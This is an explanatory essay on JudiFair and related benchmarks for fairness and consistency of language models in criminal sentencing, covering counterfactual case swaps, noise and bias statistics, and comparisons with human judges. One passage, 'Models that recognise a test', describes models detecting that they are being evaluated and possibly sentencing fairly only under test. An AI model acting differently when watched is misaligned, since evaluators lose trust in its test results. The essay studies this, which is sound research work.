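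Until November 2025 the guidelines gave judges some direction on these facts, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) preserves the old text. Judges could give a shorter sentence because of a defendant's youth, on the grounds that brains keep developing into the mid-20s and that young people are more impulsive and easier to rehabilitate. Education and family responsibilities were "not ordinarily relevant", though the loss of a caretaker could sometimes justify a reduction. Amendment 836 deleted these provisions. The commission intended no change in outcomes, and judges may still rely on the same facts.

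A model that gave a 22-year-old less time than a 60-year-old for the same burglary would lose marks on JudiFair, while a US federal judge could lawfully do the same and cite the defendant's youth. Family duties are not among JudiFair's 65 labels. The law also keeps changing. In April 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) approved deleting 26 of the 298 specific offence characteristics in its guidelines because courts rarely used them. The change took effect in November, so a test built on the old list would already be out of date.

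### From a judgment to 177,100 case versions

JudiFair starts from real Chinese criminal judgments in *LEEC* (2023), an existing collection in which legal experts marked the facts that might influence sentencing. For each fact, the experts recorded its value and the "trigger sentence" that states it. Hu and colleagues took 1,100 documents and thirteen of their labels from LEEC, and added the remaining labels themselves.

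Suppose one of the documents describes a theft by a man. To test the effect of the defendant's sex, the software searches the text for the trigger sentence, which states that he is male. If it finds no exact match, a language model looks for a passage with the same meaning and experts check the result. Some facts must be inferred, such as the level of the court from its name. The software then replaces the trigger sentence with "Defendant is male", "Defendant is female" or "Defendant is non-binary" and leaves the rest unchanged. Any two of the resulting versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ in a single extra-legal factor. For age, the new value must differ from the real one by more than ten years, so that the change is large enough to matter.

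Chinese judgments do not usually mention the defendant's sexual orientation or the judge's savings. Labels like these have no existing text to replace, so every version includes an added sentence.

Each version goes to the model as a separate query. If the male and female versions arrived together, the model could see what had changed and make its answers match. Every query has the same instruction to act as a judge and return a prison term in months. Hu and colleagues first tried the prompt in 420 queries, running each one three times to see how much the answers varied. The full set has one version for every document and value:

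1,100 documents × 161 values = 177,100 versions

The total equals the complete grid, so it seems to include combinations that the exclusions later remove.

For one file, the effect of the defendant's sex is then a subtraction:

effect in file i = y_i(female) − y_i(male)

Here y_i is the sentence in months that the model gives to each version of file i. Nobody can do this subtraction for a real defendant because, as *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) points out, we can observe what happened to a person but never what would have happened to the same person with a different characteristic. Tests of discrimination therefore have to construct a comparator. A human judge who has just sentenced the man will remember the file when the woman's version arrives, but a model that receives the two versions in separate queries has no memory of the first, so a tester can get a sentence for each.

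*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into a free toolkit that requires no programming. A developer enters a model's name and a temperature, and the toolkit sends the model the JudiFair files, collects the sentences and runs the statistics. Users can also upload results from a model on their own computers or add new labels. In a trial on three models that Hu and colleagues had also tested, JustEva found inconsistency, bias and unequal error in all of them. A developer could use it to check a legal product before release, but the check would cover only the labels in the test.

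### Swaps that make no sense

Real case files do not mention the judge's savings, so a model's reaction to a file that does may reveal little about real cases. The test partly controls for this by comparing two equally odd files, one in which the judge has no savings and one in which the judge has a million yuan. The oddness alone should not produce a difference between them. But people rarely mention a fact without a reason, so a model trained on human writing may infer that the savings matter because somebody included them. The test would then exaggerate the effect of such facts.

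Contradictions are a more serious problem. A file can contain several references to December, and rewriting them all would be laborious. Hu and colleagues instead insert a statement that puts the crime in summer and adds that, if later descriptions differ, "this one shall prevail". Every version of that file except the winter one then contradicts itself. If the model gives a different sentence in the summer version, the cause could be the season or the contradiction. Combining results from several hundred files would not remove this problem if contradictions tend to push sentences in the same direction.

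One remedy is to check each change for coherence before using it. *PROSE* (2026), a method for correcting models that convict too readily, does this for facts that could clear a defendant. Its instructions include checking whether a new fact needs only a small change, relates to the case and fits the order of events. For example, a threat that might justify the defendant's violence must come before or during it. A similar check on JudiFair would reject a summer date in a file full of December events, and could also catch a male victim in a rape case. It would also make the dataset smaller and perhaps less representative, because short files with few details would pass most easily.

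### Characteristics that cannot change alone

In 2018 the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection to counterfactual tests of race, which ask how a court would have treated a defendant if only the defendant's race had been different. Race is partly made up of social facts, such as where people live and how institutions treat them, so a test cannot change race and leave all of those facts the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that, as a result, there may be no firm boundary between what constitutes race, which the test should change, and what race merely causes, which the test should hold fixed.

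JudiFair's household registration label has the same problem. China registers every citizen in a particular place, and the registration affects access to local schools and public services. Changing a defendant's registration from local to another province alters one line of the file, but real defendants registered elsewhere often also differ in education, job and distance from family. The test therefore compares a local defendant with one who is registered elsewhere but whose circumstances are otherwise those of a local.

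*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) responds by changing the linked facts together. If registration affects schooling, a tester who changes the registration also changes the schooling by the amount a causal model predicts. This makes the comparison more realistic, but the tester needs a defensible model of how registration affects a person's life, and people who disagree about the model will disagree about whether the court discriminated. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* accepts this and treats race as a summary of more specific features. Researchers must state which features they include so that others can challenge the choice.

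*What's in a Name?* (2024), a test that varied people's names in questions to language models, gives a more modest answer by claiming to measure only the effect of names. Since names correlate strongly with race and sex, a gap between names may still amount to "disparate impact", the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a group without a sound justification even though nobody applied a racial rule. This answer works well for a model, which knows a defendant only through text. If the sentence "Defendant is from an ethnic minority" adds four months to a prison term, the model has made a mistake, whatever race or ethnicity turns out to be. Even if the sentence adds nothing, defendants from minorities may still be worse off, because their real files also differ in names, places and ways of speaking. JudiFair also uses one value for all of China's 55 recognised minorities, so it would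 miss a penalty that applied to only one or two of them.

### Facts that stand in for other facts

Some labels indicate how serious the crime is. In China, intermediate courts hear first-instance cases that could lead to life imprisonment or death, while primary courts hear most others. When a tester changes "primary" to "intermediate", a model may reasonably infer that the case is more serious than the rest of the file suggests. Restrictions on the defendant's liberty before trial can have the same effect. Court level and pretrial restrictions were two of the labels with the most bias in Hu and colleagues' results.

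If a model gives a longer sentence because of the level of the court, that is probably unfair, since the file already describes what the defendant did and the court's level adds nothing to it. But this mistake comes from reading too much into a detail, which is different from hostility towards a group. A developer might fix it by removing the court's name from the file, but that would not help if the model were reacting to the defendant's sex, which was obvious from the facts.

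*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute", since it can suggest class or education as well as ethnicity. It adds that a model may associate a surname with an elite university without favouring people who have it. JudiFair avoids the ambiguity of names by stating the characteristic outright, but the choice of cue still affects the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same race or gender to models in tasks outside the courtroom. It took the direction of bias that most cues agreed on as the reference, and a test with a single cue reached a different conclusion 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Explicit statements were among the cues that often disagreed with the others, so a careful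 tester would repeat a JudiFair test with names or dialect before relying on its result.

The form of the question also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Switching between rating applicants one at a time and ranking them against one another made about as much difference as the demographic signals. In JudiFair, the model sentences one case at a time, as courts usually do, so the results may not carry over to a system that ranks cases by severity.

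### Files written after the verdict

Courts write judgments once they know the result, and they tend to set out the facts that support it. A model given those facts reads a version of events that already leans towards the sentence. Sometimes the hint is explicit, as in a sample case from *AR-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in Chinese judgments. A man had lent his bank account to an illegal fundraising scheme, and the section headed "Fact" includes the prosecutors' recommendation of less than a year in prison or a short detention, plus a fine.

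A hint of this kind appears in both versions of a counterfactual pair, so it cannot by itself create a gap between men and women, but it can hide one. If prosecutors recommend ten months and the model copies the figure, it will give the same sentence in both versions even if it would have treated them differently without the recommendation. Testers can delete the recommendation, but they cannot easily undo a court's selection of facts. Files that the parties wrote before the trial would be better material and would also show what the defence had argued.

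### One country's law

The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) calls JudiFair the first large-scale effort of its kind but notes that it covers only the Chinese legal system, a limit Hu and colleagues also acknowledge. Some labels, such as household registration or referral to a court's judicial committee, would need replacing in other legal systems. JustEva makes it easy to add labels, but someone who knows the local law still has to decide which crimes to exclude for each label. For US federal courts, they would also have to decide whether a fact is irrelevant only to the guideline range or to the whole sentence.

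Even in China, JudiFair's 65 labels do not cover every fact that might improperly influence a decision. *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, by Xie, He and colleagues, tests one omitted influence by adding social media sentiment to labour disputes. No such list can be complete, so a model's passing result applies only to the factors tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Counterfactual pairs are informative only if a model treats them like real cases. During tests of whether they behave as their developers intend, advanced models have sometimes written that the situation looks like a test. JudiFair's files would be easy to recognise as tests because they begin by telling the model to ignore its identity as an AI, and many contain an isolated statement about someone's religion or sexual orientation. A model that detected signs of a fairness test could impose the same sentence in both versions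 of a case but behave differently in a working court system.

Testers can make their cases harder to recognise as tests by using the court's own software and wording, and by submitting the two cases in each pair days apart, among ordinary cases. They cannot be sure that this has worked. The uncertainty mainly makes good results less trustworthy, because a model that detects a test is more likely to appear fairer than usual than to appear more biased. A difference between men's and women's sentences would still need explaining.

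## Consistency: whether like cases get like decisions

A model that gives a male burglar 24 months and a female burglar 26 may have reacted to the defendant's sex. The difference may also be random, and the model might have given the man 26 months if asked again. A tester has to separate these explanations to find out whether the model treats like cases alike.

Decisions on like cases can vary in four ways. A model can decide the same case file differently on two occasions. It can change its decision after an edit that should not matter, such as moving the crime from winter to summer. Two models can disagree about the same file, and so can two human judges. The remedies differ. For example, a court can avoid disagreement between models by using only one, but that model's own decisions may still be inconsistent.

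### Noise and average error

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein examine unwanted variation in professional judgment. They use a formula from statistics that divides error into two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between the decisions and the right answers. Noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around their average. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the square of the noise. Each error can be written as m + u, where m is the average error and the u's average zero. Squaring gives m² + 2mu + u². The middle term averages to zero, which leaves m² plus the average of u², and that average is the square of the noise.

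In the earlier example, each judge sentenced twelve burglars for whom the right sentence was 24 months. Three of those judges divide up like this:

| Judge | Average error² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, who gives 12 or 36 months for no reason | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| C, who gives everyone 36 months | 144 | 0 | 144 |
| D, who gives women 20 months and men 28 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Judges B and C have the same total error, although B is inconsistent and C is harsh. A benchmark that scores a model only by its mean squared error would give both the same score.

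The formula also counts all of Judge D's errors as noise, although the burglar's sex fully explains them. Noise in this sense includes any variation among decisions in like cases, whether it comes from chance or prejudice. Finding the cause takes an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

### JudiFair's inconsistency score

Hu and colleagues score each model on how often its answers change after an irrelevant edit:

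Inconsistency = Σ w_l p_l / Σ w_l

Here l is a label, such as sex or season, and p_l is the share of documents in which the model's answer changes when the label's value changes. The weight w_l is the number of usable documents for that label. Suppose that 1,000 documents test the defendant's sex and 20% of the answers change, while 500 documents test occupation and 8% change. The score is

(1,000 × 0.20 + 500 × 0.08) / (1,000 + 500) = 240 / 1,500 = 16%

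Hu and colleagues report an average inconsistency of over 15% across fifteen models at temperature 0, but in the next sentence they write that around 18% of documents led to different outputs. The scores in their results table average 20.6%, because two models, LFM 40B and a small version of DeepSeek R1, score above 55%. Without those two, the average is 15.0%. The most consistent model, GLM 4 Flash, scores 7.5%.

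The score treats a change from 36 months to 37 like a change from 36 to 180, so it shows how often sentences move but not how far. A more serious weakness is that the formula has no baseline, because it never compares two runs of the unedited file. Take the model from the temperature example, which writes 36 months 67% of the time, 48 months 24% and 60 months 9%. The probability that two runs on an identical file produce different sentences is

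1 − (0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09²) ≈ 49%

A tester who changed "male" to "female" between the runs would record 49% inconsistency for a model that ignored sex completely.

The results at temperature 1 suggest this is a real problem. The average score across thirteen models is 67%, and Amazon's Nova Lite rises from 18.6% at temperature 0 to 83.7% at temperature 1. The edits were the same at both temperatures, so randomness must account for the rise. It presumably matters less at temperature 0, but readers cannot tell from the published scores whether it contributes one percentage point or ten. Hu and colleagues ran repeated trial queries beforehand, but the formula does not use them. They also found fewer significant biases in the more inconsistent models, as one would expect if random variation hides small effects.

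To measure how often the answer changes without any edit, a tester can run the unedited file several times. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of models that label contracts, did this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options. Jev changed 4 of 90 labels when the request asked for a different amount of output, and also 4 of 90 when the same request was repeated. Without the repeated runs, Jev would have looked sensitive to the form of the request.

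*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how consistently four models gave moral verdicts on unedited scenarios, then edited the scenarios. A model's verdict was more likely to flip after an edit if its verdicts on the unedited scenario had been inconsistent, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. In a close case almost any edit may change the answer, so a criminal sentence that changes when the season is edited does not prove that the model gives the season any weight.

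### One legal question, twenty answers

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares leading models to Judge James Shull, whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from the bench in 2007 for settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models which party should win in each of 500 US federal appeals in which one of the judges had dissented. They put each question to each model 20 times at temperature 0. Another model had first condensed each case to its facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that the three models would not recognise it.

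Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering and has a fixed temperature of 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received. Nothing changed between runs, so the conflicts came from random variation alone.

These rates are not directly comparable with JudiFair's. A question counts as unstable even if just one of its 20 runs gives a different answer, although in that case two runs picked at random would disagree only 10% of the time. The questions were also hard by design, since they had divided experienced judges.

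A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument, so a losing party who saw only one of them could not tell that another run might have gone the other way. The models were also mostly inconsistent on different questions. All three were inconsistent on only 24 of the 500, compared with 11.5 expected by chance, so question difficulty explains only a little of the instability.

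### Newer models and other tasks

More recent models still vary, even at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 50 prompts, in ten separate runs. It made the same choice every time on 40 prompts. On the other ten, two randomly chosen runs disagreed about 32% of the time, so the disagreement rate across all 50 prompts was 6.4%.

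Models disagree with one another more than a single model disagrees with itself across repeated runs. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply written rules to Korean customer-support conversations and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement across three runs of the same request ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agreement between models from different companies was only 0.55 when the rules were in Korean and 0.71 when they were in English. Having the models write out reasons before deciding raised these figures to 0.64 and 0.78. Both tests use models as graders, so they are only indirect evidence about courts, but they suggest that a court's choice of supplier could affect more cases than randomness does.

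In the best-controlled experiment, models decided whether customers who complained about banks should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had each of 1,000 complaints rewritten in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, social status and places, with instructions to keep every fact. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time from GPT-5-mini. The 36 versions did not all get the same decision for 14.6% of complaints with GPT-4o-mini and 22.9% with GPT-5-mini.

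To trace where Jev's variation came from, Priest also resubmitted identical texts, shuffled the order of the options and had two different models write every version. About 1.6% of the variation within a complaint came from effects of the suggested writer that appeared in both models' rewrites, and 12% came from random variation and the order of the options. Nearly all the rest depended on which model had rewritten the complaint and on the particular wording. With only one rewrite in each style, much of this could easily have looked like an effect of age or class. Some rewrites altered a fact, but the instability was nearly as high among the rewrites that two independent auditing models had cleared.

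Averaging would help Judge B more than it helps here. Priest reworded each text in three standard styles and took the majority decision. For GPT-4o-mini, disagreement about money fell from 4.1% to 3.6%, which could be chance. Averaging works well when errors are independent, and three rewordings of one text probably share many errors.

Legal scholars disagree about how much this sensitivity matters. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that proposals to let models interpret contracts and statutes suffer from a "reliability gap", because small changes to the prompt can change the answer. They compare the method to a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The paper criticises earlier work by Arbel and Hoffman, among others. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts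 and asked people and models to predict it, so the right answer was known. Lay people were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% and the models 88%. The answers stayed the same across different models and prompts.

Models can also be very consistent when a rule determines the outcome. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotive stories to cases about loans, medical triage and academic appeals, and eight models' decisions hardly changed. It estimates that comparable stories affect people's decisions about a hundred times as much. Sentencing leaves more room for variation when the law allows a wide range of sentences.

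Models are not always more consistent than people. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two runs of one model reached 78.3% agreement when listing the legal issues in 50 judgments, while two human experts reached 88.1%. Agreement on the legal references attached to those issues was 73.2% for the model and 97.1% for the experts.

A model that gives every offender 24 months is perfectly consistent, so a tester also needs edits that should change the result. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) includes both edits that should change the result and edits that shouldn't, and a good model changes its decision only for the first kind. Priest ran a similar check by strengthening or weakening the facts of a complaint. The difference in outcome was at least 49 times the largest gap between styles, so the models were not consistent across styles simply because they ignored what the complaint said.

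### How much human judges differ

The American judge Marvin Frankel started the modern debate with *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), in which he complained that judges' power over sentences was almost unchecked. *Noise* repeats one of his examples, about two men with no criminal record who had cashed counterfeit cheques. One got 15 years for a cheque of $58.40, and the other got 30 days for a cheque of $35.20.

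In such stories, the cases may have differed in some way that nobody mentioned. A 1981 survey avoided this problem by giving 208 federal judges the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and *Noise* calculates that two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on average when sentencing the same case. The book divides this variation into "level noise", which arises because some judges are harsher overall, and "pattern noise", which arises because judges disagree about which cases deserve harsher sentences. Each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years. The squares of the standard deviations add, so the total standard deviation was about 3.4 years.

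Real decisions vary widely as well. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared the asylum decisions of US immigration judges. In Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences in the strength of their claims seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Congress responded to Frankel's criticism with a 1984 law that led to binding sentencing guidelines. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. The U.S. Sentencing Commission compared judges who sat in the same city, using sentences from 30 cities between 2005 and 2017. In *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), it found that in most of the cities the length of a sentence depended increasingly on which judge got the case. In 2010, the legal scholar Ryan Scott had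 reported a similar trend in Boston. Where no mandatory minimum applied, the three most lenient judges there gave sentences averaging 25.5 months or less, and the two harshest gave sentences averaging 51.4 months or more.

Researchers who cannot give many judges the same file sometimes train programs to imitate them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, did this for Chinese criminal courts. They trained a separate program on past sentences from each of seven regions, then had all seven "virtual judges" sentence the same cases. Their Legal Inconsistency Coefficient is the average disagreement:

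LInCo = (1/n) Σ S_c

Here n is the number of test cases and S_c is the standard deviation of the virtual judges' sentences in case c, after rescaling by the spread of the real sentences. The coefficient measures inconsistency between groups of human decisions, while JudiFair measures changes in a single model's answers. Wang and colleagues found much larger differences between regions than between programs trained on male and on female defendants. In their opening example, two thieves in different regions each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan, but one got six months and the other got nine.

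Wang and colleagues also found more inconsistency for minor crimes. Providing a venue for drug users had a coefficient of 0.870, for instance, and fraud 0.457. Part of this pattern may come from the rescaling, because sentences for minor crimes are short and close together, so a difference of a few months counts for more. The virtual judges' sentences also differed slightly when they were trained on artificial data with no inconsistency, so the coefficient includes some error from the programs themselves.

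In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) applied the same idea to individual judges, having found that judges tend to take offence when a direct test is suggested. The study used 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, for which the Civil Code lists factors but does not rank them. Programs trained on one judge's rulings predicted that judge better than a program trained on everyone's, even though the general program had 20 to 100 times as much data. The best single-judge program scored 92.85% on a standard accuracy measure, against 82.63% for the general program, but the single-judge programs did not predict other judges well. This is good evidence that judges have stable habits, but weaker evidence about how much two judges would differ on the same case, because a judge who nearly always chose the mother would be easy to predict, and judges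 in different regions may see different families.

### The hungry judges

Testing whether a human judge is consistent from one day to the next is harder, because the judge will remember the case. The most famous evidence is indirect. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

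Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the cases did not come up in random order. The parole board tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and those without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had one, so the success rate would fall during a session even if hunger did not affect the judges' decisions. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

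Andreas Glöckner (2016) pointed out another possible cause. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce much of the drop, though not necessarily all. Daniel Lakens has also argued that the effect is too large to believe, because if hunger were that powerful, people would notice its effects everywhere. The study probably exaggerates the influence of meals and may not show any, so it is a poor argument for replacing judges with models. The evidence that judges differ from one another is much stronger.

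### One model for every case

If a country gave all its burglary cases to one fixed model, a burglar's sentence would no longer depend on which judge heard the case. The court could also reduce the model's own variation by setting the temperature to 0, reusing stored answers for identical files and using a standard format. Given the figures from Miami and Boston, this is a serious argument for automation.

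But the model's average error would remain, and it would apply to everyone. Suppose 100 judges each hear 100 burglary cases, and each judge has a 10% chance of misreading a rule that matters in every case. On average, ten judges will get it wrong and 1,000 of the 10,000 burglars will receive the wrong sentence. A single model with the same 10% chance of misreading the rule also produces 1,000 wrong sentences on average, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

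A mistake that every court makes is also harder to notice. When human judges read a rule differently, their decisions conflict, and lawyers can use the conflict to appeal. The US Supreme Court chooses many of its cases because lower courts disagree. If every court used the same model, there would be no such conflict. In one pair of results in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, the label was the same on every run for 24 of 30 contract questions in the first result and 25 in the second. Three of those repeated labels in the first and four in the second were wrong, but a consistency test would have counted them as successes.

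Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a related argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). Applicants rejected by one employer for an arbitrary reason can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same program, that reason can shut them out everywhere. A defendant's closest equivalent to applying elsewhere is an appeal, which helps little if the appeal court consults the model that passed the sentence.

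Using several models would help only if they made different mistakes. The three models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with one another on 70–79% of answers but with the real courts on only 46–54%. The models may have agreed because the condensed versions of the cases favoured one side, but similar training on similar texts is an equally plausible explanation. In the experiment by Arbel and Hoffman, the models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. If courts relied on such models, the errors would mostly affect people with unusual arrangements, and a second model might well make the same errors.

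An error in a single model is easy to correct once found, because one update reaches every court. Reducing the differences in sentencing among hundreds of American judges took an act of Congress, and those differences grew again when the sentencing guidelines became advisory. To find the model's error, a court would need people who still decide some cases without seeing the model's answer.

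## Bias: whether irrelevant characteristics push sentences one way

JudiFair's inconsistency score measures how often a model's sentence changes after an irrelevant edit, but not the direction of the change. Suppose that changing the defendant from a man to a woman makes one model add two months in half of the files and remove two months in the other half. That model gets the same score as one that adds two months every time, but only the second is biased. To measure bias, a tester has to keep the sign of each change and check whether the changes cancel out.

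### From thousands of sentences to one coefficient

Hu and colleagues do this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much one quantity changes when another does. They run a separate one for each model and label:

ln(y + 1) = γ + Σ α_j Treated_j + Σ β_i ID_i + ε

Here y is the sentence in months. Treated_j is 1 if the file contains the alternative value j, such as "Defendant is female", and 0 otherwise. ID_i is 1 for every version of document i and 0 otherwise, so its coefficient β_i, called a fixed effect, accounts for whatever makes that crime more or less serious than the rest. γ is a constant, and ε is the part of the sentence the equation does not explain. The tester wants to estimate α_j, the effect of value j compared with the reference value.

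Because of the fixed effects, the regression never compares a murder with a theft. If every document has a male and a female version, α is just the average difference within documents:

α = (1/n) Σ [ln(y_i(female) + 1) − ln(y_i(male) + 1)]

The logarithm expresses the effect as a proportion and stops a few very long sentences from dominating the result. Adding one keeps the logarithm defined when the sentence is zero. Hu and colleagues also cluster the standard errors by document, so their estimate of α's uncertainty allows the unexplained parts of sentences for the same document to be related.

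A coefficient of 0.05 is easier to judge in months. For a 24-month sentence:

(24 + 1) × e^0.05 − 1 ≈ 25.3

The changed fact adds about 1.3 months. The same coefficient adds about six months to a ten-year sentence and about six days to a three-month one.

An average increase of 1.3 months is unlikely to be spread evenly across files, so it can understate the effect in some of them. Most models in JudiFair changed their sentence in only about 15% of documents after an edit. If all the sentences started at 24 months, the overall average would then mean an average net increase of about eight and a half months in the files whose sentences changed and none in the rest.

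The main regression also misses some of the most serious changes in sentence. A model that chooses life imprisonment or death has to leave the number of months blank, so the regression excludes these answers. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting life imprisonment and suspended death sentences as 400 months and immediate death sentences as 600. The number of biased labels hardly changed.

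### Ninety-six chances to look biased

Even a fair model will rarely produce coefficients of exactly zero. Hu and colleagues call an effect significant at the 0.1 level if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. But they test 96 alternative values for each model, so a model with no bias at all would still show 9.6 significant effects on average. They use a binomial test to ask whether a model has more than chance would explain:

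P(at least k) = Σ_{m=k}^{96} C(96, m) × 0.1^m × 0.9^(96−m)

C(96, m) is the number of ways to choose m values out of 96. The probability of getting at least 12 significant effects by chance is 25%, so 12 would be weak evidence of bias. The probability of getting at least 16 is about 3%, and the probability of getting at least 20 is about 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the 96 tests are independent, which they are not. For example, the tests for Muslim, Buddhist and Christian defendants all use the same atheist version for comparison, so if a model happens to give unusual sentences in that version, all three can look significant. Suppose the tests came in 24 groups of four, and the four in each group always agreed. The average number of significant effects would still be 9.6, but the probability of 16 or more would rise from 3% to 21%. The probability of 26 or more would still be below 1%.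 Dependence of this kind could therefore change the conclusion when the count is borderline, but not when it is far above chance.

A significant coefficient also doesn't prove that the model reacted to the characteristic, because it may have reacted to the wording. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested name effects in hiring, lending and medical triage, and included two checks that JudiFair lacks. The first compared made-up groups with no demographic difference, to see how often the method found bias where there was none. The second planted disparities of known size to see whether the method detected them. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

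### What JudiFair found

At temperature 0, 14 of the 15 models had more significant effects than chance would explain. The exception, LFM 40B, may be unbiased or may be too inconsistent for its biases to show. On average, the models had at least one significant effect for 26 of the 65 labels, compared with about nine expected by chance. Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, had the most, with 39.

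Demographic labels such as age and religion produced significant effects more often than non-demographic ones. Hu and colleagues also report slightly more bias for procedure factors than for substance factors, but the difference is negligible. Their counts for all 15 models add up to significant effects for 40% of procedure labels and 39% of substance labels.

The appendix lists the significant coefficients, which show the direction and size of the effects. The table below converts some of them into months for a 24-month sentence.

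| Change in the file | Models with longer sentences | Models with shorter sentences | Range of significant effects, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant: male to female | 6 | 3 | −1.1 to +2.9 |
| Defendant: Han to ethnic minority | 2 | 6 | −3.3 to +1.0 |
| Defendant: registered locally to registered in another province | 2 | 2 | −0.5 to +0.3 |
| Defendant: a million yuan in savings to none | 1 | 8 | −3.0 to +2.1 |
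| Victim: a million yuan in savings to none | 2 | 6 | −2.0 to +1.6 |
| Court: primary to high | 11 | 0 | +0.4 to +2.4 |
| Before trial: no restrictions on liberty to restrictions | 8 | 1 | −1.1 to +2.5 |

These figures contradict part of Hu and colleagues' summary, where they write that models with a significant effect generally treated women more leniently, as human judges tend to. In the appendix, twice as many models gave women longer sentences as gave them shorter ones. The six models that were harsher on women are also the six that were more lenient to ethnic minorities. This may be a coincidence, but both results could also come from a common cause such as a coding error, so neither safely supports a claim about how models treat women or minorities.

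Hu and colleagues also write that models tend to punish defendants with rural household registration more severely, and they compare this with a penalty that Jiang and Kuang found for rural migrants in Chinese courts in 2018. But they tested local registration against registration in another province, which could be rural or urban. The significant effects went in both directions and were small, about two weeks or less on a 24-month sentence.

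The results for wealth are more uniform but harder to explain. Eight of the nine models with a significant effect gave penniless defendants shorter sentences than defendants with a million yuan. Leniency towards the poor could explain this, but not why six of eight models also gave shorter sentences when the *victim* was penniless, as if a crime against a poor person mattered less. The large number may instead have acted as an anchor, since Chinese sentences for theft and fraud rise with the sum involved. But then a judge with a million yuan should have raised sentences too, and six of the nine models with a significant effect for the judge's savings gave longer sentences when the judge had none. The largest effect in the appendix is in LFM 7B, a very small model, where making the judge penniless would cut a 24-month sentence to about 14 months.

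Court level has the clearest effect, because all eleven models it significantly affected gave longer sentences in a high court than in a primary court.

Hu and colleagues found that the more accurate models had more biases. They suggest that models learn the courts' inequities and sentencing patterns together. Randomness could also explain part of the link between accuracy and bias, because a model whose answers are mostly noise will be inaccurate and will show few significant effects. The researchers also found no sign that newer or larger models were less biased. But most of the models they tested were small and non-reasoning, so this is weak evidence about the models a court could buy in late 2026.

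### Who gets the blame in newer models

Tests of more recent models have mostly covered blame, money or selection instead of prison terms. For *Harsher on Male?* (2026), Si, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a narrator describes their own misconduct and asks for advice. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". The ten models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

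In scenarios about couples, the models blamed male narrators entirely about 23 percentage points more often than female narrators. GPT-5.4, for example, entirely blamed 90% of the men and 68% of the women. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 points for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. In disputes at work or in public places, the average gap was about six points. Models that reasoned before answering showed the same pattern.

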